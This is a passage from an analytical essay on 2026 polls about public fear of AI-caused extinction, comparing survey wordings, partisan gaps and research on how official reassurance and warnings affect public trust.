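
Other pollsters asked about harm from AI acting on its own and from people misusing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to do harm. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

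Donald Trump's assurance that the robots "will not be taking over" therefore addresses the less common of the two worries, as does Sunak's remark about losing sleep, which concerned only extinction.

The answer options also affected how many people seemed to want a halt. In Politico's poll, Public First made people choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS likewise found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. Some of those who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have accepted a slowdown instead.

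Wording matters even more in polls about extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll from before Coxon's resignation that asked whether extinction was likely. A later poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether the risk was high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

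| Source | Date in 2026 | American respondents | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Pulse of NH | October | Adults | High risk of extinction | 33% |
| Blaze Media | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a significant risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% |
| Blaze Media | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
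| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |

Polls on whether Americans fear extinction by AI agree much more than their headlines suggest. A campaigner can accurately report that a quarter of Americans fear it or that three-quarters do, because the lower figures count people who think the danger is large, and the higher ones include people who merely take it seriously.

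Most people who feared extinction from AI did not consider AI a priority. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Many people may already have been following Sunak's advice. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator* to the Associated Press, but his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said of AI.

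That interview appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which reports a late September survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago. Sixty-four percent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, which suggests that people who feel powerless themselves can still want the state to act.

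### Party differences

In Politico's poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters gave the most extreme answer, but 72% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 61% of Trump voters. Harris voters favoured a pause over continuing by 58% to 28%. Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%, and nearly half of them did not want the United States to fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

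Other pollsters found a wider gap between the parties. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious in a survey from 18 to 21 September. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. But CBS found that views did not follow party closely.

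The polls are weak evidence that Trump's denials widened the gap between mid-September and October. In Politico's poll, the share who saw at least a significant risk differed by 9 points between the two groups of voters. The October gap on a "high" risk was 16 points. But the pollsters used different words, and one sorted people by their 2024 vote while the other sorted them by party. With several hundred people per group, chance could also account for much of the difference.

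### Whom people believe

Public First asked people in six countries whether employees of AI laboratories sincerely feared that AI would kill everyone or were promoting their products. Digi24 gives no percentages, but reports that people in all six tended to think the warnings were sincere. Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to think they were marketing. The question was about staff, so the answers are weak evidence of how people judge chief executives such as Dario Amodei.

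A Quinnipiac poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. But a person may distrust a company's promises and still believe its staff when they call their own product dangerous, since the admission could cost the company money.

Government promises to deal with AI risk are also unlikely to reassure most Americans, because they doubt the government will keep them. In mid-May, before the summer's break-ins, two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Republicans were divided, even though their party held the White House. By late September, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

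Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American group that favours new technology, thinks this fear will fade. He told Politico that most people had heard frightening stories about AI without feeling its benefits, and noted that in every country except Spain at least a third of respondents rarely or never used it. If he is right, people who use AI often should be much less worried than others. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users were worried, compared with half of all Americans. Using AI often therefore does not seem to reassure people much, although daily users may be worried about jobs or schools rather than extinction.

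### What the polls cannot show about Trump's denials

None of these polls measures the effect of a leader's reassurance. Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction. He called the idea a hoax in a post on 14 September, the middle day of Politico's poll, so some respondents answered before the post and others after it. CBS, Reuters and YouGov began their September surveys later. By then people had heard the denials, Coxon's warning and the company heads' calls for a slowdown within about ten days, and no survey can separate their effects from a single set of answers.

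Trump may have reassured some people despite the high level of concern, which might have been higher without his denials. The lower concern among Republicans does not prove that he reassured them, because they may have been less worried beforehand or may have thought more about China.

Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) treats the 63% as a moral panic comparable to the Salem witch trials, and praises Trump's resistance to the majority as a sign of character. To a reader who agrees, an alarming poll makes denying the emergency look braver. The column says the poll shows a major shift since December 2025, but its earlier figures are about data centres, so they cannot show that fear of extinction has grown.

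### Questions that pollsters repeated

Answers to a repeated question are better evidence of change. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% chose one of the two most worried answers. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November, 43% did.

The Statement on AI Risk, Sunak's speech and the Bletchley summit all came between those two dates, yet concern did not rise. It fell slightly, by barely more than the sampling error, and few Americans can have followed a speech in London. Still, six months of prominent warnings from scientists and company heads, mixed with some reassurance, had no detectable lasting effect on answers to the question.

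Since 2016, YouGov (2023) has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5% chose robots or AI. The share jumped by ten points in 2023, after the extinction statement, but ChatGPT had also appeared by then, so the warnings may explain only part of the rise. Respondents could also choose AI as a likely cause without feeling worried about it.

Over the longer term, American opinion has divided by ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Trump's opposition to AI rules may have kept conservatives' concern down while everyone else's rose. It is just as possible that liberals became more afraid because Trump and the technology companies had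 grown close. Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, so Democrats had more confidence to lose.

Public opinion has changed little over shorter periods. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in the four days to 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With a sample of that size, a three-point rise could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Yet 69% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed news of AI companies' calls for a slowdown.

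Either the events of September changed few minds about AI in general, or alarm and denial pushed people in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI had already risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, so strong feeling in a September poll may long predate Coxon's resignation.

### When reassurance calms and when it costs trust

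Researchers have studied official reassurance for decades, mostly for disease, food and natural disasters. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that people who knew little about a hazard judged its risk largely by how much they trusted the authorities responsible for it, while trust made little difference for hazards they knew well. Most people cannot assess a frontier model themselves, so their reaction to a minister's assurance about AI probably depends heavily on how much they trust the minister.

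Reassurance can also calm people who ought to be careful. In early 2009 a long series of small tremors frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local technician predicted a large earthquake. On 31 March Bernardo De Bernardinis, an official of the civil protection agency, told a television reporter that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors because of the official message, although families there traditionally spent the night outside after a tremor. An appeal court cleared six scientists of manslaughter but upheld De Bernardinis's conviction over some of the deaths.

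A large earthquake was unlikely that week, since most such series of tremors end without one. De Bernardinis could have said so and still advised people to take their usual precautions, but he presented the low probability as no danger at all. Citizens can do little about a frontier model themselves, so misplaced calm about AI would do harm mainly by making it easier for governments to delay protections.

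Reassurance that turns out to be wrong can leave the public feeling betrayed, as it did in Britain over BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers insisted for years that British beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. An official inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied, because they believed the risk to people was remote, but that they had been so anxious to prevent a scare that they reassured people too much.

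Sunak was more careful than the ministers of the 1990s, and if an AI catastrophe came close, he could show that he had warned of it. A leader who has called the danger a hoax could not, and people might then doubt the government's instructions when they most needed to follow them.

Experiments with messages about Covid-19 vaccines also count against vague reassurance. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues reported testing such messages on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take a vaccine, and it lowered their trust in the health authorities and encouraged conspiracy theories. Openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks increased trust but made people less willing to take it, so a health minister may have to choose between trust and vaccination rates. A minister who talks about AI has less to lose by being open, because AI testing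 can go ahead without the public doing anything.

### False alarms

Alarm may also reduce trust if the disaster never comes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false, apparently because people there had learned to ignore warnings. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

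The result was different for hurricanes. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed South Carolina residents in 1996, after two storms had threatened the coast and then struck elsewhere. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people left for the second storm. Many had used the forecasts to decide for themselves, and may have seen a near miss as a reasonable warning rather than a mistake.

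Warnings work better when they include a probability. In a 2015 laboratory study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the chance of freezing. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference.

These studies are only a loose guide to AI. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within an hour, and Oklahoma residents may hear dozens, whereas an extinction warning may take years to test. Still, the form of a warning matters. If 2027 ends without AI getting out of control, a prediction that it would do so by then will look false, and people may then discount better-founded warnings too. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% risk within a decade does not have this problem, because one quiet year would not make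 it look false.

### Tests of messages about AI

Philip Trippenbach works at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages and asking which was the most compelling and which the least.

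Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants. This suggests that people are open to warnings of catastrophe when they can picture how it would happen, but are unmoved by abstract warnings of extinction.

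Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weakness of extinction messages partly through terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. That theory is in doubt because a large multi-laboratory attempt to replicate one of its classic findings failed. The paper's simpler explanation, that people respond to dangers they can connect with their own lives, fits the results just as well.

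The test has two other limits. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could pull down the average for the whole theme. This seems to have happened to mental health, whose average rose to about zero when one message about an AI therapist was excluded. Participants also chose between messages on a screen, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or wrote to a representative, so a winning message may not have moved anyone to act.

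In the foundation's analysis, Trippenbach and colleagues argued that three years of warnings about extinction had failed to mobilise the public, and that repeating the message more widely would not be enough. But in September 2026 Coxon's warning about extinction got attention that this analysis would not have predicted, perhaps because it came with a resignation and a named company. It is still unknown whether that attention will become lasting political pressure.

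Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of existential harm. Together with Jain's poll, this suggests that campaigners can persuade many people that extinction is possible without making them treat it as urgent.

A distant danger might feel closer to people who imagine living through it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives under some future policy. Participants answer questions about their circumstances, and the system drafts an opening. They then continue the story for about six minutes, accepting or rejecting the system's suggestions. In one opening, budget cuts to medical training mean that the participant must wait 14 months for a specialist.

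Two preregistered experiments covered science funding (1,007 participants) and protecting satellites from cyberattack (894 participants). Comparison groups either read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated. In both experiments, the personal stories made the danger feel closer. The difference was almost 0.4 standard deviations compared with the expert's story and 0.8 to 0.9 compared with unrelated writing.

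Their effect on policy views varied by issue. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story and by 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. Support for science funding rose by 0.16 and 0.10 respectively, and the 0.10 increase was not statistically significant. People who knew little about science funding changed their views more than people who knew a lot.

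Neither experiment was about AI risk, and the satellite result may overstate how well the technique would work for AI, because few people have firm opinions about satellite security while many Americans now have strong feelings about AI. The technique would also work for implausible dangers, since it changes how near an event feels without giving any evidence of its probability. A government that used it to build support for safety rules could expect opponents to use it to make the loss of a job or a race with China feel just as near.

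Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* comes closer to testing reassurance. Britons listened to five policy messages about AI and moved a dial from 0 to 100 to show how persuasive each moment was. The best messages named someone responsible, a concrete consequence and a remedy. Messages that offered hope without saying who would deliver it did well while people were listening, but lost their appeal once people reflected on them and divided people by party. By that standard, "peace of mind" is a weak promise on its own, and Sunak was wise to attach it to a funded institute.

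### How to measure the effect of a leader's reassurance

An experiment could separate the effects that the September polls run together. Researchers would first ask participants about their politics, their trust in government and their fears about AI. A week or two later they would randomly assign each person to watch one of four short statements by a politician:

- a speech on an unrelated subject;
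- a warning that AI might cause a catastrophe;
- the same warning, followed by an account of what the government is doing and advice not to worry now;
- a flat denial that the danger exists.

Researchers could test whether people accept reassurance about AI risk mainly from their own party by showing them an actor playing an invented senator. Half the participants would see the senator labelled as a Republican and half as a Democrat, and the researchers would explain afterwards that the senator was invented. This version would not capture people's loyalty to a real president, so a second might use genuine recordings of one.

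Afterwards, participants would estimate the probability of a catastrophe, rate their worry and their trust in the speaker, and say whether they supported a law on frontier AI. They would also get a link for writing to their representative. Researchers could tell from the clicks whether reassurance reduces political pressure or only worry, which matters for judging Sunak's advice.

Such effects are likely to be small, so the experiment has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

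15.7 / d²

people. For a difference of 0.1 that is about 1,570 per statement, or some 6,300 in total. Detecting a difference of the same size between Republicans' and Democrats' reactions takes about four times as many people, or roughly 25,000. Few of the polls on AI come anywhere near that.

Two weeks later, half the participants in each group would read a factual report of a serious AI incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, while the others read unrelated news. The researchers would then measure trust in the speaker again. If people respond to AI as they did to BSE, those who had heard the flat denial should lose more trust than those who had heard about preparations. If both groups lost equally little trust, denial would damage trust in leaders less than the history of BSE suggests.

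Existing surveys offer a cheaper test. Public First could compare the Americans who answered on 13 September with those who answered on 15 September, after Trump's posts about a hoax. The comparison would be rough, because he had already dismissed the danger several days earlier and people who answer a survey on its first day may differ from those who answer on its last.

A panel that interviews the same people repeatedly would avoid the second problem. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same questions from February and March 2026 (1,330 adults) and from June and July (1,320). A third round could show which people changed their minds after the summer. It could not show whether Trump, Coxon or the company heads had caused the change, because nearly everyone heard from all of them in the same few days.
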